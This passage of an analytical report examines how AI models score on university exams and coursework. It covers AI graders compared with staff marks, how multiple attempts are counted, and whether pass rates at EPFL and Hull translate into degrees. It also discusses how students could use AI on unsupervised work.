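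Some evidence suggests that reading an image was already a minor problem by late 2024. Puthumanaillam and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same homework and exam questions as screenshots and as typed text. On first attempts, it scored only 0.8 to 1.8 points lower on the screenshots, depending on the type of question. This is a good test of whether ChatGPT could read equations from a picture. It is a weaker test of how ChatGPT handles questions where the picture contains essential information, such as the layout of a circuit, because the published scores don't separate those questions from the rest.

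Results on questions with figures are mixed. o3 beat every student on the Kaiserslautern thermodynamics exam, which included diagrams, but two of the four models tested on the Iranian electronics questions did poorly. Electronics may also have been a harder subject, so the figures may not be the only reason for the poor results.

Models can now read images much messier than a printed diagram. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 graded the handwritten exam papers of 60 students, and the instructor reviewed every grade report (*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, 2026). This required the model to read images, but grading handwriting is a different task from solving a problem with a figure.

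Researchers who repeat the EPFL study therefore have less reason to drop questions with figures. Unlike projects or labs, these questions often have answers that a marker can check against a key, so including them would replace part of the range with an actual score. To correct the old scores, someone would have to recover the dropped questions from the original exam papers.

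## Who marks the answers, and how many attempts count

Two markers with the same answer key can give the same open answer very different marks. Borges and colleagues had 33,904 open answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, too many for teaching staff to read, so they used GPT-4 to mark them. They also had eight answers to every question, while a student in an exam hands in one. The choice of marker and the way the eight answers are counted both affect the score, even if the questions and their weights match the course exactly.

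### Three ways to mark an open answer

Suppose the thermodynamics exam asks how much work an ideal heat engine does if it takes in 800 J of heat at 600 K and releases waste heat at 300 K. The efficiency is 1 − 300/600 = 0.5, so the answer is 400 J. One student uses this formula but multiplies incorrectly and writes 450 J. Another uses the wrong formula for efficiency, 300/600, which also happens to equal 0.5, and writes 400 J.

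A program that only compares the final result with the key gives the first student nothing and the second student full marks. A lecturer's marking guide might instead give five points for the formula, three for applying it to the heat and two for the result. The first student would then get eight out of ten, and the second would get five, or three if the guide gives no credit for a result reached by a wrong method.

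A language model can also mark the answers. On EPFL's four-grade scale, it might grade the first answer as mostly correct. Its grade for the second depends on whether it detects the wrong formula.

| Marking method | Right formula, 450 J | Wrong formula, 400 J |
|---|---|---|
| Match the final result | 0 | 10 |
| Marking guide | 8 | 3 or 5 |
| Language model with four grades | 6.6 if "mostly correct" | 10 if it misses the error, 3.3 if it grades the answer "mostly incorrect" |

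Over a whole exam, the two kinds of error can cancel. Let a be the share of answers with a sound method but a wrong result, and c the average credit that the guide gives them. Let b be the share with a right result from faulty reasoning, and d the average credit that the guide takes away. If all other answers get the same marks either way, then

score from the guide − score from matching results = ac − bd.

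In the physics exam that Kortemeyer gave ChatGPT, five of the 30 answers reached the right result by faulty reasoning, and another five reasoned correctly but got the wrong result through a calculation slip. Marking by hand would therefore have changed the score of 47% by a few points at most. A newer model that can use a calculator should make fewer slips. If it still reaches some right results by faulty reasoning, marking only the final results will give it too high a score.

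### EPFL's check of its GPT-4 grader

GPT-4 had instructions to grade strictly and to judge accuracy and completeness before choosing one of four grades, worth 1, 0.66, 0.33 and 0 points. To check these grades, 28 teaching staff from 11 courses marked four answers to each of 933 questions on the same scale. The answers came from two models with two prompts each, and the staff did not know which model or prompt had produced an answer. They spent about five minutes on each of the 3,732 answers, or more than 300 hours in total.

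This comparison tests whether GPT-4 uses the four grades as staff do. The staff were not using their usual marking guides, so it doesn't test whether the four grades reproduce a course's own marks. For example, an answer that would earn eight out of ten in the course has to be graded either 10 or 6.6.

GPT-4 tended to avoid the ends of the scale. It gave the top grade to only 61% of the answers that staff considered correct, and it rated 74% of the answers that staff considered incorrect as "mostly incorrect". At that rate, a set of completely wrong answers would score at least 24%. Because GPT-4 marked good answers down and bad answers up, the errors partly cancelled, and its grades were on average only 2.75 points higher than the staff's.

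The true average difference is probably about a point larger, at about 3.7 points. The published table gives the average staff mark for one set of GPT-3.5's answers as 57.7%, but the 11 course scores in that column average 53.7%.

Individual courses differed much more, by 8.5 points on average and by 26 in the worst case. The table shows two courses with large gaps. "Step by step" is the simple reasoning prompt, and "fixed routine" is one of the two prompts that have the model check its own work.

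| Course | Answers from | Prompt | Staff marks | GPT-4's marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software Engineering | GPT-4 | Step by step | 62.2% | 85.9% |
| Software Engineering | GPT-3.5 | Step by step | 47.9% | 72.9% |
| Mathematics of Data | GPT-4 | Step by step | 52.1% | 65.4% |
| Mathematics of Data | GPT-4 | Fixed routine | 94.5% | 68.9% |

With a pass mark of 70%, GPT-4's answers in Software Engineering would fail if staff marked them and pass comfortably if GPT-4 did. With a pass mark of 50%, GPT-4's answers would pass either way, but GPT-3.5's would fail if staff marked them and pass if GPT-4 did.

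The largest gap is in the other direction, in Mathematics of Data, where changing the prompt raised the staff marks by 42 points and GPT-4's marks by less than four. A new prompt rarely makes that much difference, so the staff may not have marked consistently either.

The full table has 44 scores from each marker, one for each combination of course, model and prompt. At a pass mark of 50%, using GPT-4's marks instead of the staff's turns five fails into passes and no passes into fails. Four of the five are for GPT-3.5's answers, so this kind of error casts more doubt on GPT-3.5's pass rate on open questions than on GPT-4's. At 60%, eight fails become passes and three passes become fails.

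GPT-4's marking does not seem to have been biased towards its own answers. It marked them about 3.4 points higher than the staff did, and GPT-3.5's answers 4.1 points higher.

### Newer models as markers

More capable models do not necessarily mark more like course staff. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), seven models marked 56 student projects that teaching assistants had already marked. All seven were harsher than the assistants on average, some extremely so.

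| Model | Average difference from teaching assistants, out of 100 | Correlation with their marks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −6.3 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −10.2 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −21.3 | 0.71 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | −26.9 | 0.68 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −40.9 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −41.2 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −48.1 | 0.61 |

Haiku 4.5's marks had the smallest average difference from the assistants' marks but the lowest correlation with them, and it marked only 50 of the projects. Opus 5.5's marks were 41 points too low on average, but its ranking of the projects was closest to the assistants'. A researcher who knew about the gap could correct it by adding 41 points to every mark, but adding the same number to every mark would not fix a poor ranking.

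The assistants may have been too lenient, but a claim about a course grade has to use the standard the course applies. The comparison also disadvantaged the models somewhat, because they used a slightly different marking guide and had no record of whether the students' code ran.

The same models gave much higher marks to projects written by AI. After two rounds of revision, Opus 5.5's projects averaged 94% when the other six models marked them. These projects may have been better than most student projects, or the models may reward features typical of AI writing. Teaching assistants would have to mark both sets to settle this.

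Alexander also planted errors in copies of one AI-written project that had averaged 95%. A copy with a wrong main finding lost only three points, scoring 92%, and one that left out an adjustment it claimed to have made got 90%. Only made-up data caused a large drop, to 14%. The marking guide had 26 items, so a single error couldn't lower the score much unless a special rule covered it, as one did for made-up data.

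Models marked their own final projects about nine points higher than other models did, mainly because of Haiku 4.5 (37 points higher) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (23 points higher). Opus 5.5 marked its own projects seven points lower than the others did. When a model marked the same project three times, its marks differed by almost four points on average, so a single mark just above or below the pass mark is weak evidence of a pass or a fail.

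### Handwritten exams and law exams

Models come closer to staff marks on exams and quizzes than on projects, although some studies overstate the agreement. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, compared AI marks with those of teaching assistants on 3,945 answers to calculus questions. They mainly used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. Its marks were 0.40 points lower on average, and 68–86% were within one point, depending on the quiz. Two questions shown in the paper are worth only three and four points, so being within one point can still mean a difference of a third or a quarter of the marks.

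Independent reviewers judged about 11% of the AI's evaluations to be wrong. Some errors came from misread handwriting, which would not affect typed answers. In others, as in the heat engine example, the AI took marks off for valid methods missing from the marking guide, or was too lenient when an answer followed the expected steps but reasoned incorrectly. This leniency could be a particular problem for marking AI answers, if they tend to look like standard solutions even when they are wrong.

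In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, Claude Opus 4.6's marks correlated at 0.97 with the instructor's on 20 computer graphics exams. The model's marks were higher by 0.68 out of 20, or 3.4 points out of 100. However, the instructor had revised 18 marks after comparing the two sets, and eight of these changes brought the instructor's mark into line with the model's. The agreement must have been somewhat lower before the revisions.

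Agreement also depended on the type of question. The two graders gave the same mark on 99 of 100 multiple-choice answers but on only 62% of answers to analysis questions. On two questions about refresh rates, the model gave marks for correct definitions even when students had not addressed the point of the question.

The paper's literature review describes an earlier thermodynamics exam at ETH Zurich on which GPT-4 was too strict about who should pass. About 95% of the students it passed had actually passed, but it identified only about half of the students who did. At EPFL, GPT-4 was slightly too generous, so a correction that works for one exam could make the marks on another worse.

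Even within law, results vary by subject. *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and Nonn, 2026) measured agreement with expert markers on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. With a sample solution and a marking guide, the models reached up to 0.91 in public law but 0.60 in criminal law. *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of up to 0.93 with professors' marks when the model had a detailed guide. A correlation can't show whether a marker is too harsh, because taking 40 points off every exam would leave it unchanged.

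### Blind marking by course staff

Researchers can avoid the problems of AI markers by mixing AI answers with students' answers and giving them all to the course's usual markers. If the markers don't know that some answers come from a model, they can't hold those answers to a different standard.

*Perception, performance, and detectability of conversational artificial intelligence across 32 university courses* (Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a comparison of student and ChatGPT answers at New York University Abu Dhabi. Lecturers supplied ten questions per course and three student answers to each question. The researchers added three answers from the January 2023 version of ChatGPT and shuffled all six. Three graders marked them using the course's marking guide and model solutions. The graders were teaching assistants, researchers, doctoral students or senior students who had done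 very well in the course, and nobody told them that some answers came from AI.

ChatGPT did about as well as the students or better in nine of the 32 courses, though the paper's discussion section gives the number as 12. "About as well" means that the difference was not statistically significant, and a comparison of only 30 answers from ChatGPT with 30 from students could easily miss a real difference. ChatGPT was furthest behind on questions that involved mathematics. The three markers agreed poorly in six courses, four of them based on essays, so even staff marks can be unreliable.

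This study's results are better evidence about marks than EPFL's automatic grading, but they still aren't course grades. The ten questions could come from labs, homework, quizzes or exams, and the study did not weight them as the course would. It also excluded multiple-choice questions and any question with an image.

Newer blind studies of ordinary coursework are rare. Researchers at the University of Reading secretly submitted whole exam scripts written by AI, and the markers missed nearly all of them. Stanford University (2026) reports a blind test in which 16 law professors made nearly 3,000 comparisons of answers to students' questions about contract law. They strongly preferred AI answers to those of other professors, but the test was about tutoring rather than exams.

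Law professors at the University of Maryland graded AI models' exam answers on the same curve as their students' answers. TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) reports that GPT-4-turbo had earned grades from D to B+ and that OpenAI's o3 earned three A+s in spring 2025. A year later, GPT-5.5 earned grades from B+ to A+ on eight exams, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). The professors' summary does not mention blind marking. They attribute one of o3's low grades in 2025 to human error, and one mistake can noticeably change the result of such a small study.

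### How many attempts count

Suppose a model has the same chance p of solving a question on every try. If it gets up to k tries and learns after each one whether it was right, its chance of solving the question is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A majority vote is different because nobody says which answers are right. The table compares the rules for a question on which the model gives either the right answer or one particular wrong answer. A coin toss decides tied votes.

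| Rule | 60% chance per try | 30% chance per try |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 60% | 30% |
| Majority vote over eight tries | 71% | 13% |
| Up to five tries | 99% | 83% |
| Best of eight tries | 99.9% | 94% |

Voting helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong. This may partly explain why the vote at EPFL scored 65.8%, barely above the 65.1% for the simple step-by-step prompt.

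Extra tries help less than the formula suggests because models fail repeatedly on the same questions. If GPT-4 had had a 65% chance of answering correctly on every try at every question, its best-of-eight score would have been almost 100%, but it was 85.1%. In Kortemeyer's physics course, ChatGPT rarely recovered from a mistake in the homework, even with extra tries and hints. Luck also played a part. ChatGPT solved one thermodynamics problem in a single try on the exam but failed a version with different numbers in the homework.

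Scoring a single attempt matches an exam. A majority vote over eight answers could match a take-home assignment with short answers, because a student can compare eight answers at home before submitting one. Allowing several attempts with feedback matches online homework like that in the physics course. Best-of-eight scoring matches hardly any course, because students would have to be allowed to submit eight answers and keep the best mark.

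A course score can combine these rules. Suppose assignments count for 10% and exams for 90%, and GPT-4 does equally well on both kinds of question. Even with the generous best-of-eight score on assignments and a single step-by-step answer on exams, its course score is 0.1 × 85.1 + 0.9 × 65.1 = 67.1%. Using best of eight on exams too would add 18 points, but students get only one try in an exam.

For open questions, taking the best of eight grades also makes generous marking errors more likely to count. If GPT-4 had a 5% chance of grading a wrong answer as correct, independently each time, a question with eight wrong answers would have a 34% chance of getting full marks. Using the most frequent grade would almost eliminate the effect of such isolated errors, but not of consistent leniency like GPT-4's in Software Engineering.

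Projects raise the same issue when students can revise their work. Alexander's task comes from a course in which students get one round of feedback. The models averaged 59% on their first submissions, about 72% after one round of feedback and 76% after two, so the score after one round is the closest match to the course. Feedback helped the strongest model, Opus 5.5, much less. It scored 92% on first submissions and 95% after two rounds.

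## From courses to a whole degree

A model that passes most of the courses in a degree programme may still not qualify for the degree. Borges and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 courses and reported the share of these it passed in each degree programme. Whether those passes would be enough for a degree depends on the courses they didn't test and the university's graduation rules. Whether a student could graduate by using AI depends mostly on how much of the work is unsupervised.

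### EPFL's nine programmes

The table combines pass rates from the journal article by Borges and colleagues with course counts from the preprint's appendix. The three first-year programmes cover the first year of a bachelor's degree.

| Programme | Required courses tested | All courses tested | Passed at 50% | Passed at 60% | Passed at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering, first year | 5 of 12 | 5 | 80.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
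| Chemistry, first year | 6 of 9 | 6 | 83.3% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Life science, first year | 7 of 11 | 7 | 85.7% | 71.4% | 57.1% |
| Physics bachelor's | 8 of 26 | 9 | 100.0% | 55.6% | 33.3% |
| Computer science bachelor's | 10 of 21 | 12 | 91.7% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Computer science master's | 5 of 10 | 8 | 100.0% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| Data science master's | 3 of 9 | 10 | 90.0% | 70.0% | 30.0% |
| Physics, online | not given | 11 | 100.0% | 63.6% | 27.3% |
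| Life science, online | not given | 8 | 85.7% | 71.4% | 57.1% |

GPT-4 passed four of the five first-year engineering courses tested, at the 50% mark. With only five courses, a different result in one would change the pass rate by 20 percentage points. Nobody tested the other seven required courses, so GPT-4 could pass anywhere from 4 to 11 of the 12, or 33% to 92%. In the physics bachelor's, it passed all eight required courses in the sample, so it could pass anywhere from 8 to all 26 of the required courses.

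If the eight physics courses were a random sample of the 26, some of that range would be unlikely. If GPT-4 would fail six of the 26 courses, the chance that a random sample of eight would include none of those six is only 8%. With two failures instead of six, that chance rises to 47%, so passing all eight courses doesn't show whether GPT-4 would fail two of the 26 or none.

The courses weren't a random sample either, because lecturers volunteered their material. Courses with many written questions were easier to include than those built around a lab or a project, so the untested courses probably include more lab and project work, for which there is no evidence of how well AI performs.

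Only three of the ten courses tested in the data science master's are required, so the 90% pass rate mostly describes performance in optional courses.

Some courses also count towards more than one of the nine pass rates, because a course can belong to several programmes. The programmes' course totals add up to 76, but the study has only 50 courses. In first-year engineering, chemistry and life science, GPT-4 passed four of five, five of six and six of seven courses respectively at the 50% mark. At 60% it passed three, four and five, and at 70% two, three and four. This would happen if chemistry had the same five courses as engineering plus one in which GPT-4 scored at least 70%, and life science had those six plus another such course. The question counts (1,343, 1,417 and 1,477) also fit this explanation. The three programmes' results may therefore agree largely because the same courses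 are counted three times.

Borges and colleagues' text and table disagree on the share of courses GPT-4 passed at the 50% mark. The text reports 83% to 100%, depending on the programme, with an average of 91.7%. The table gives 80% for engineering, and its nine rates average 90.7%. Both the preprint and the journal version contain this mismatch. A single typing error can't explain it, because changing engineering to 83.3% would raise the table's average only to 91.1%.

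The mismatch is larger at the 70% mark. The text gives a range of 23% to 50% and an average of 37%, but the table gives 27% to 57% and 44%. In two rows, the pass rates also don't match the number of courses listed. The computer science master's pass rate of 83.3% is impossible with eight courses but would fit six, and the online life science rates would fit seven courses rather than eight. Coverage of required courses is 31% for the physics bachelor's, slightly below the 33% that the researchers give as the lowest. These errors are too small to change the overall pattern, but anyone who needs the figure for a particular programme would do better to recalculate it from the public data.

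### Two failures in 26 courses

A model with a 91.7% pass rate would fail, on average, about 2.2 of the 26 required courses in a programme (26 × 0.083). If students must pass every required course, a model that fails two doesn't graduate.

If the model had an independent 91.7% chance of passing each course, its chance of passing all 26 would be 0.917²⁶, or about 11%. It would need a 97.4% chance in each course to have an even chance of passing them all, and with 99% in each, the chance would be 77%.

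This calculation is only a rough guide, because failures tend to cluster. GPT-4 was weak at mathematical derivations, so it would probably fail several courses in a mathematical degree and few in one based on programming. A model that passes every course in nine degrees out of ten but only 17% of the courses in the tenth has an average pass rate of 91.7% and graduates from nine of the ten. A model that fails exactly two of 26 courses in every degree has a slightly higher average, 92.3%, but never graduates. A given average pass rate can therefore go with almost any chance of getting a degree.

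### Rules for graduating

Some universities don't require students to pass every course. Suppose a degree has 26 equally weighted courses, graded from 1 to 6, with 4 as the pass mark. A model gets 4.5 in 24 courses and 3.0 in the other two.

| Rule | Does the model graduate? |
|---|---|
| Pass every course | No |
| Average at least 4.00 over the whole degree | Yes, with 4.38 |
| Average at least 4.00 in every block of three or four courses | Yes if the two low grades are in different blocks, no if they are in the same one |
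| Average at least 4.50 over the whole degree | No |
| Average at least 4.00 and pass a thesis | Only if it passes the thesis |

Under the block rule, a block of three courses with grades of 4.5, 4.5 and 3.0 averages 4.0, which is just enough to pass. If two of the grades are 3.0, the average drops to 3.5 and the block is failed. The same 26 grades can therefore lead to a degree or not, depending on how the university groups the courses.

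The minimum average for a degree can be stricter than the pass mark for a single course. In Kortemeyer's study, ChatGPT earned credit for a physics course with a grade of 1.5 but would have needed a higher average to graduate.

Retakes help a model that failed a course through bad luck, but not one that failed because it can't carry out an experiment. A model with a 50% chance of passing each of its two remaining courses passes both 25% of the time with one attempt at each, and 56% of the time if it can retake each course once.

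### EPFL's rules

EPFL combines most of these rules. In its ordinance on the assessment of studies, EPFL (2015) divides courses into blocks and groups. A student whose weighted average in a block is at least 4.00 gets the credits for every course in it, including those with a failing grade. In a group, which typically holds optional courses, students get credits only for the courses they pass.

To apply these rules to GPT-4, one needs to know what percentage earns a 4. Lecturers can show students a grading scale, which EPFL (2025) defines in an addendum to its assessment handbook as a description of how marks become grades. The percentage may therefore differ between courses. A simple scale would run in a straight line from 1 for no marks to 6 for full marks:

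grade = 1 + 5 × (share of marks).

On this scale, a score of 50% earns a 3.5, which is a fail, and the passing grade of 4 requires 60%. Pass rates at the 60% mark average 68% over the nine programmes, which would mean more than eight failures in 26 courses. But GPT-4's overall score of 65.8% corresponds to a grade of about 4.3. Its written answers would therefore be good enough if EPFL looked only at the average over the whole degree, but far short of the standard if it required a pass in every course.

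EPFL's blocks are between these extremes. Borges and colleagues anonymised the courses in their main results, so readers can't match the scores to blocks or credits and work out exactly where GPT-4 would end up. The physics programme can at least show what the rules would require.

Under EPFL's *Règlement d'application du contrôle des études de la section de physique* (2024), the first year has two blocks, weighted 44 and 16. Students need an average of 3.50 in the first block after the winter exams to continue to the spring semester, and an average of 4.00 in each block by the summer. On the straight-line scale, these averages correspond to 50% and 60%, so a model that scored 55% throughout would continue to the spring semester but fail the year.

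Mathematics would be the main difficulty in the first block. When EPFL staff marked GPT-4's step-by-step answers in Analysis I, a mathematics course, they gave them 37%. Physics students take an advanced version of analysis, and their autumn course has a weight of 8 in the block of 44. If GPT-4 scored 37% there as well, its grade would be 2.86, or 2.75 after rounding to the nearest quarter. It would then need an average of

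(44 × 4 − 8 × 2.75)/36 = 4.28

in the rest of the block, or about 66% of the marks. That is close to its overall score in the study, so it might or might not pass.

The second block poses a more serious obstacle because, in EPFL's first-year physics plan for 2025–26, it includes a physics lab with an oral exam, and a model can't attend either. The lab has a weight of 4 out of 16, so a student who got the lowest possible grade of 1.00 in it could still pass the block by averaging 5.00 in the other three courses. But EPFL gives an absent student a zero and requires first-year students to have taken every course, so the model fails the year however good its other grades are.

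Even if a model passed the first year, it would face another year-long lab in the third block of the bachelor's programme, according to EPFL's *Physics 2025-26*. The master's degree ends with a project worth 30 of its 120 credits. Students must earn at least a 4.00 for the project on its own and defend it in front of their supervisor and an expert.

Retakes at EPFL would not enable GPT-4 to pass the labs. After the first year, students can retake a failed course once, in the following academic year, and only if they also failed the block or group it belongs to. According to EPFL's *Requirements for passing the Master's degree*, the second grade replaces the first even if it is lower. A student who fails an optional course can choose another, so GPT-4 could replace an option full of derivations with one in programming, but it could not replace a compulsory course this way.

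### A whole physics degree at Hull

In *Can ChatGPT pass a physics degree?*, Pimbblet and Morrell (2024) gave GPT-4 all the exams and coursework from the three-year physics degree at the University of Hull in England. They tried to get the best possible result with techniques such as rewording questions, splitting them into parts and asking for longer answers, but they did not correct what GPT-4 wrote. As university teachers, they knew better than most students which prompts would help. They also marked the answers themselves, using the published marking schemes, so the marking was not blind.

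The degree has 18 modules (Hull's term for courses), and the pass mark is 40%. GPT-4 did well in programming and worse on multi-step problems. Before any hurdles, its module marks ranged from 45% to 93%, except for a zero on the final project.

GPT-4 scored at least 40% in 17 of the 18 modules (94%), slightly above the average pass rate at EPFL, but Hull's hurdles reduced the number it passed to 13 (72%). In four of the 17, students must pass the laboratory work separately, and GPT-4's lab marks were between 0% and 30%. It also failed the project because it could not take the compulsory viva. Two of the failed labs are in the first year, so it would not have been allowed into the second.

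GPT-4 would have earned an upper second-class degree if the labs had not been compulsory. Pimbblet and Morrell calculated an overall mark of 65%, counting the project as zero and using Hull's weights of 30% for the second year and 70% for the third. The university could have excused the failed project if it was the only failure.

GPT-4's marks and the listed weights give 75% for Physics of Waves and Solid State, but the paper reports 57%, apparently with the digits swapped. Correcting this raises the final average by about a point, to 66%, and doesn't change the class of degree.

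The result is from GPT-4 in late 2023 and early 2024, when it could not read images. A current model would probably do much better in the exams, which were GPT-4's weakest written work in the first year of the degree, but it would still get no marks for laboratory work that nobody had done.

### Work that a student can hand in

A student with an AI model faces different obstacles from the model on its own. The student can attend the lab and take the viva but can't use the model in a supervised exam. In its directive on examinations, EPFL (2008) distinguishes supervised from unsupervised assessment by whether students have access to outside information. They have no such access in supervised exams, whether written or oral. Exercises done at home, coursework, and semester and master's projects count as unsupervised.

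In the EPFL example, assignments count for 10% of the grade and a supervised exam counts for 90%. A student who hands in perfect AI answers to every assignment earns 10 of the 100 points, however well the model would do on the exam questions. If the pass mark is 50%, the student still needs 40 of the 90 exam points, or 44%.

More generally, let u be the weight of the unsupervised work, a the model's score on it and m the pass mark. The student then has to score

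(m − ua)/(1 − u)

on the supervised part. The table assumes that the model scores 90% on the unsupervised work and that the pass mark is 50%.

| Weight of unsupervised work | Points from the model | Score the student needs under supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 46% |
| 30% | 27 | 33% |
| 52.6% | 47.3 | 6% |
| 100% | 90 | No supervised work |

The 52.6% is the average weight that Zumel Dumlao and colleagues found at a large American university for 2019. In a course with that weight, a student would need hardly any knowledge to pass, unless passing the exam was required. The EPFL pass rates can't show how common such courses are there, because the questions come from both supervised and unsupervised work. But EPFL publishes the assessments and weights for every course, so someone could add up the supervised shares for a whole programme.

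The Hull results show how much the shares can vary within one degree. In this table, GPT-4 does the coursework without supervision and the student takes the exam alone. The pass mark is 40%, and none of these modules has a hurdle.

| Module | Weight of coursework | Points from GPT-4's coursework | Exam score the student needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamics, Statistical Physics and Special Relativity | 20% | 13.7 | 33% |
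| Stellar Structure and Evolution | 25% | 25.0 | 20% |
| The Classical World | 40% | 35.6 | 7% |
| Physics of Waves and Solid State | 45% | 42.0 | 0% |
| Electricity and Magnetism | 50% | 43.7 | 0% |
| Intermediate Quantum Mechanics with Advanced Computation | 50% | 50.0 | 0% |

In the last three modules, GPT-4's coursework alone is enough for a pass. In The Classical World, GPT-4 failed the exam with 36%, but a student who handed in its coursework would need only 7% on the exam to pass the module. A model's weakness in exams therefore doesn't prevent a student from passing with its coursework if that coursework earns almost enough marks for a pass.

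A student at Hull would still have to pass the labs and the viva in person. Pimbblet and Morrell suggest that a determined cheat could attend the lab sessions and leave the other assessed work to GPT-4. Supervised exams would limit this strategy. The thermodynamics module, for instance, would require some knowledge of physics, and Hull's mathematics components include papers under exam conditions.

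When good grades can offset bad ones, even a small gain from AI can matter. In an EPFL course with 10% for assignments, a student who would have scored 60% on them gains four points in the course total by handing in perfect answers. On the straight-line scale, that raises the course grade by 0.2. The same gain in every course would lift a block average of 3.85, a fail, to 4.05, a pass. The gain would disappear if the student scored four or five points lower in the exams for lack of practice.

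Large courses may be where students can most easily get away with using AI. GPT-4 averaged 69.9% in EPFL courses with more than 300 students and about 60% in smaller ones. Borges and colleagues point out that large courses are often compulsory and that their lecturers have fewer ways to monitor students. But a supervised exam works about as well for 300 students as for 30, so large courses are more vulnerable only in the part of the grade that students earn at home.

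Projects are harder to classify. EPFL counts them as unsupervised, but a semester project's supervisor attends the defence and confirms what the student did. For a master's project, the expert reads the work beforehand and asks questions. A student could have a model write the thesis, but would still need to understand it well enough to answer the questions.

### Take-home exams and online courses

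When a programme has no supervised work, as is common online, a student can use a model to get almost the same score as the model itself. GPT-4 passed all 11 of EPFL's online physics courses at the 50% mark. It had the same pass rate in the physics bachelor's, but students in that programme would have to sit exams without GPT-4, while an online student might be able to submit its answers in every course. With a 70% pass mark, GPT-4 would have passed only three of the 11 online courses. Students who complete a sequence of such courses often receive a certificate rather than a degree.

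These scores come from old questions, outside any real course. In a 2024 study in *PLOS ONE*, Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading put AI answers through the university's normal marking by submitting GPT-4's exam answers under the names of 33 invented students. The exams were unsupervised take-home papers in five modules from all three years of the psychology degree, and the markers did not know about the study.

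The markers raised no concerns about 94% of the AI scripts. On average, the AI scripts earned grades about half a class higher than real students' scripts, but they did worse than the real students in the final-year module. The study is strong evidence that a student could have passed these exams with GPT-4, especially early in the degree. However, no fake student went through the whole programme, and the results don't apply to supervised exams.

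Small risks of being caught add up over a degree, as small risks of failing do. If each script had an independent 6% chance of arousing suspicion, a student who submitted 30 of them would have a 16% chance of never being suspected. The real chance could be higher, because some markers may never notice and a careful student would edit the answers. Since suspicion is not proof, a student who was flagged might still graduate.

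*Using ChatGPT to pass online courses*, by Bock, Schmallegger and Mckay, came closer to testing a complete course. Five researchers posed as undergraduate and graduate students, enrolled in online courses under false names and used only ChatGPT for the assignments. The courses were asynchronous, with no live classes, so students worked through them in their own time. Three researchers passed without anyone identifying them.

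A model in this test had to handle all the graded work in a course, including work that a set of exam questions leaves out. But the test covered only five courses, so the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is wide, from about 15% to 95%. If the true rate were 60% and each course were independent, a student would get through ten such courses undetected less than 1% of the time. However, the people in the study were new to ChatGPT's weaknesses in each course, and a student who learned from the first few courses might do better in the rest.

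A newer AI agent that operates a web browser can open a quiz, read it and submit its answers, so it could do the clicking and uploading as well as the writing, without a person at the keyboard. No one seems to have published a test in which such an agent takes a whole university course for credit, from enrolment to the final grade, let alone an online degree. Recent models' higher scores on exam questions and projects suggest that the written work would be less of a problem than it was in 2024. But an agent would also have to keep track of deadlines for months and pass any identity checks, which exam-question benchmarks don't measure.

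## When a common scoring rule is defensible, and how to score a course more faithfully

Borges and colleagues scored all 50 courses by one rule, arguing that other universities grade differently from EPFL anyway. A common rule also makes courses comparable, and it still applies if a course's own rubric changes next year. How good these arguments are depends on whether the score is meant to show what a model can do, what grade it would earn, or whether a student could pass by using it.

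### Different universities, different rubrics

A lecturer in Toronto who wants to know whether GPT-4 can solve mechanics problems doesn't need EPFL's weights, so researchers can ignore them when making a claim about capability. The best scoring rule for such a claim may even be one that few universities use. *Check The Scoreboard* tested a scheme in which a model keeps answering until it is right and gets less credit for each extra try. Of the schemes tested, this one agreed best with LLM Arena, which ranks models by users' votes.

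When courses use different rubrics, a claim about a model's grades should be based on each course's own rubric, because a score that follows none of them isn't the model's grade in any course. Suppose a model gets 80% on assignments and 60% on exam questions. At a university where the exam counts for 90% of the grade, its grade is 62%. If that exam deducts a third of a point for each wrong answer, its grade is 50%. In an online course graded only on assignments, its grade is 80%. A reader who wants to know about grades learns more from these three numbers than from a pooled score of 70%.

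Borges and colleagues apply the argument to vulnerability, where it partly works. GPT-4's accuracy on EPFL assignments is some evidence of how it would do on similar assignments at another university. The pass rates are much harder to transfer because they combine homework and exam questions in an arbitrary mix. Separate scores for assignments and exams would have let any lecturer apply their own course's weights.

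### Comparability and changing weights

If a model answers 65% of the questions correctly in both chemistry and biology, but only the chemistry course deducts a third of a point for each wrong answer, the model scores 53% in chemistry and 65% in biology under the courses' own rules. Using a common rule for both courses keeps the model from appearing worse at chemistry. A common rule is also adequate for ranking models, since the standard deduction hardly changed the order of the 31 models in *Check The Scoreboard*.

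Pooling scores doesn't really apply a common rule, though, because the weights still depend on which questions each lecturer kept. The model that scores 80% on assignments and 60% on exams would get a pooled score of 78% in a course with 90 assignment questions and 10 exam questions in the benchmark, but 62% in a course with the reverse. Researchers who want to compare courses should fix the weights, for example at half for each component, or compare only exam questions.

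A common rule also doesn't make exams equally hard. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scored eight models under the official rules of Vietnam's school-leaving exam. The economics and law papers of 2025 and 2026 had the same structure and marking rules, but a mark of 6 out of 10 was higher than those of 8% of candidates in 2025 and 74% in 2026.

If researchers publish the model's answers and label each question with its component, anyone can recalculate the course score in a few minutes when the rubric's weights change. The model will probably be out of date by then anyway. But recalculation can't help if a course adds a new kind of work. Vietnam introduced two new question formats in 2025, and the largest older set of its exam questions stops at 2023, so rescoring those questions can't show how a model handles the new formats.

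### One course under every rule

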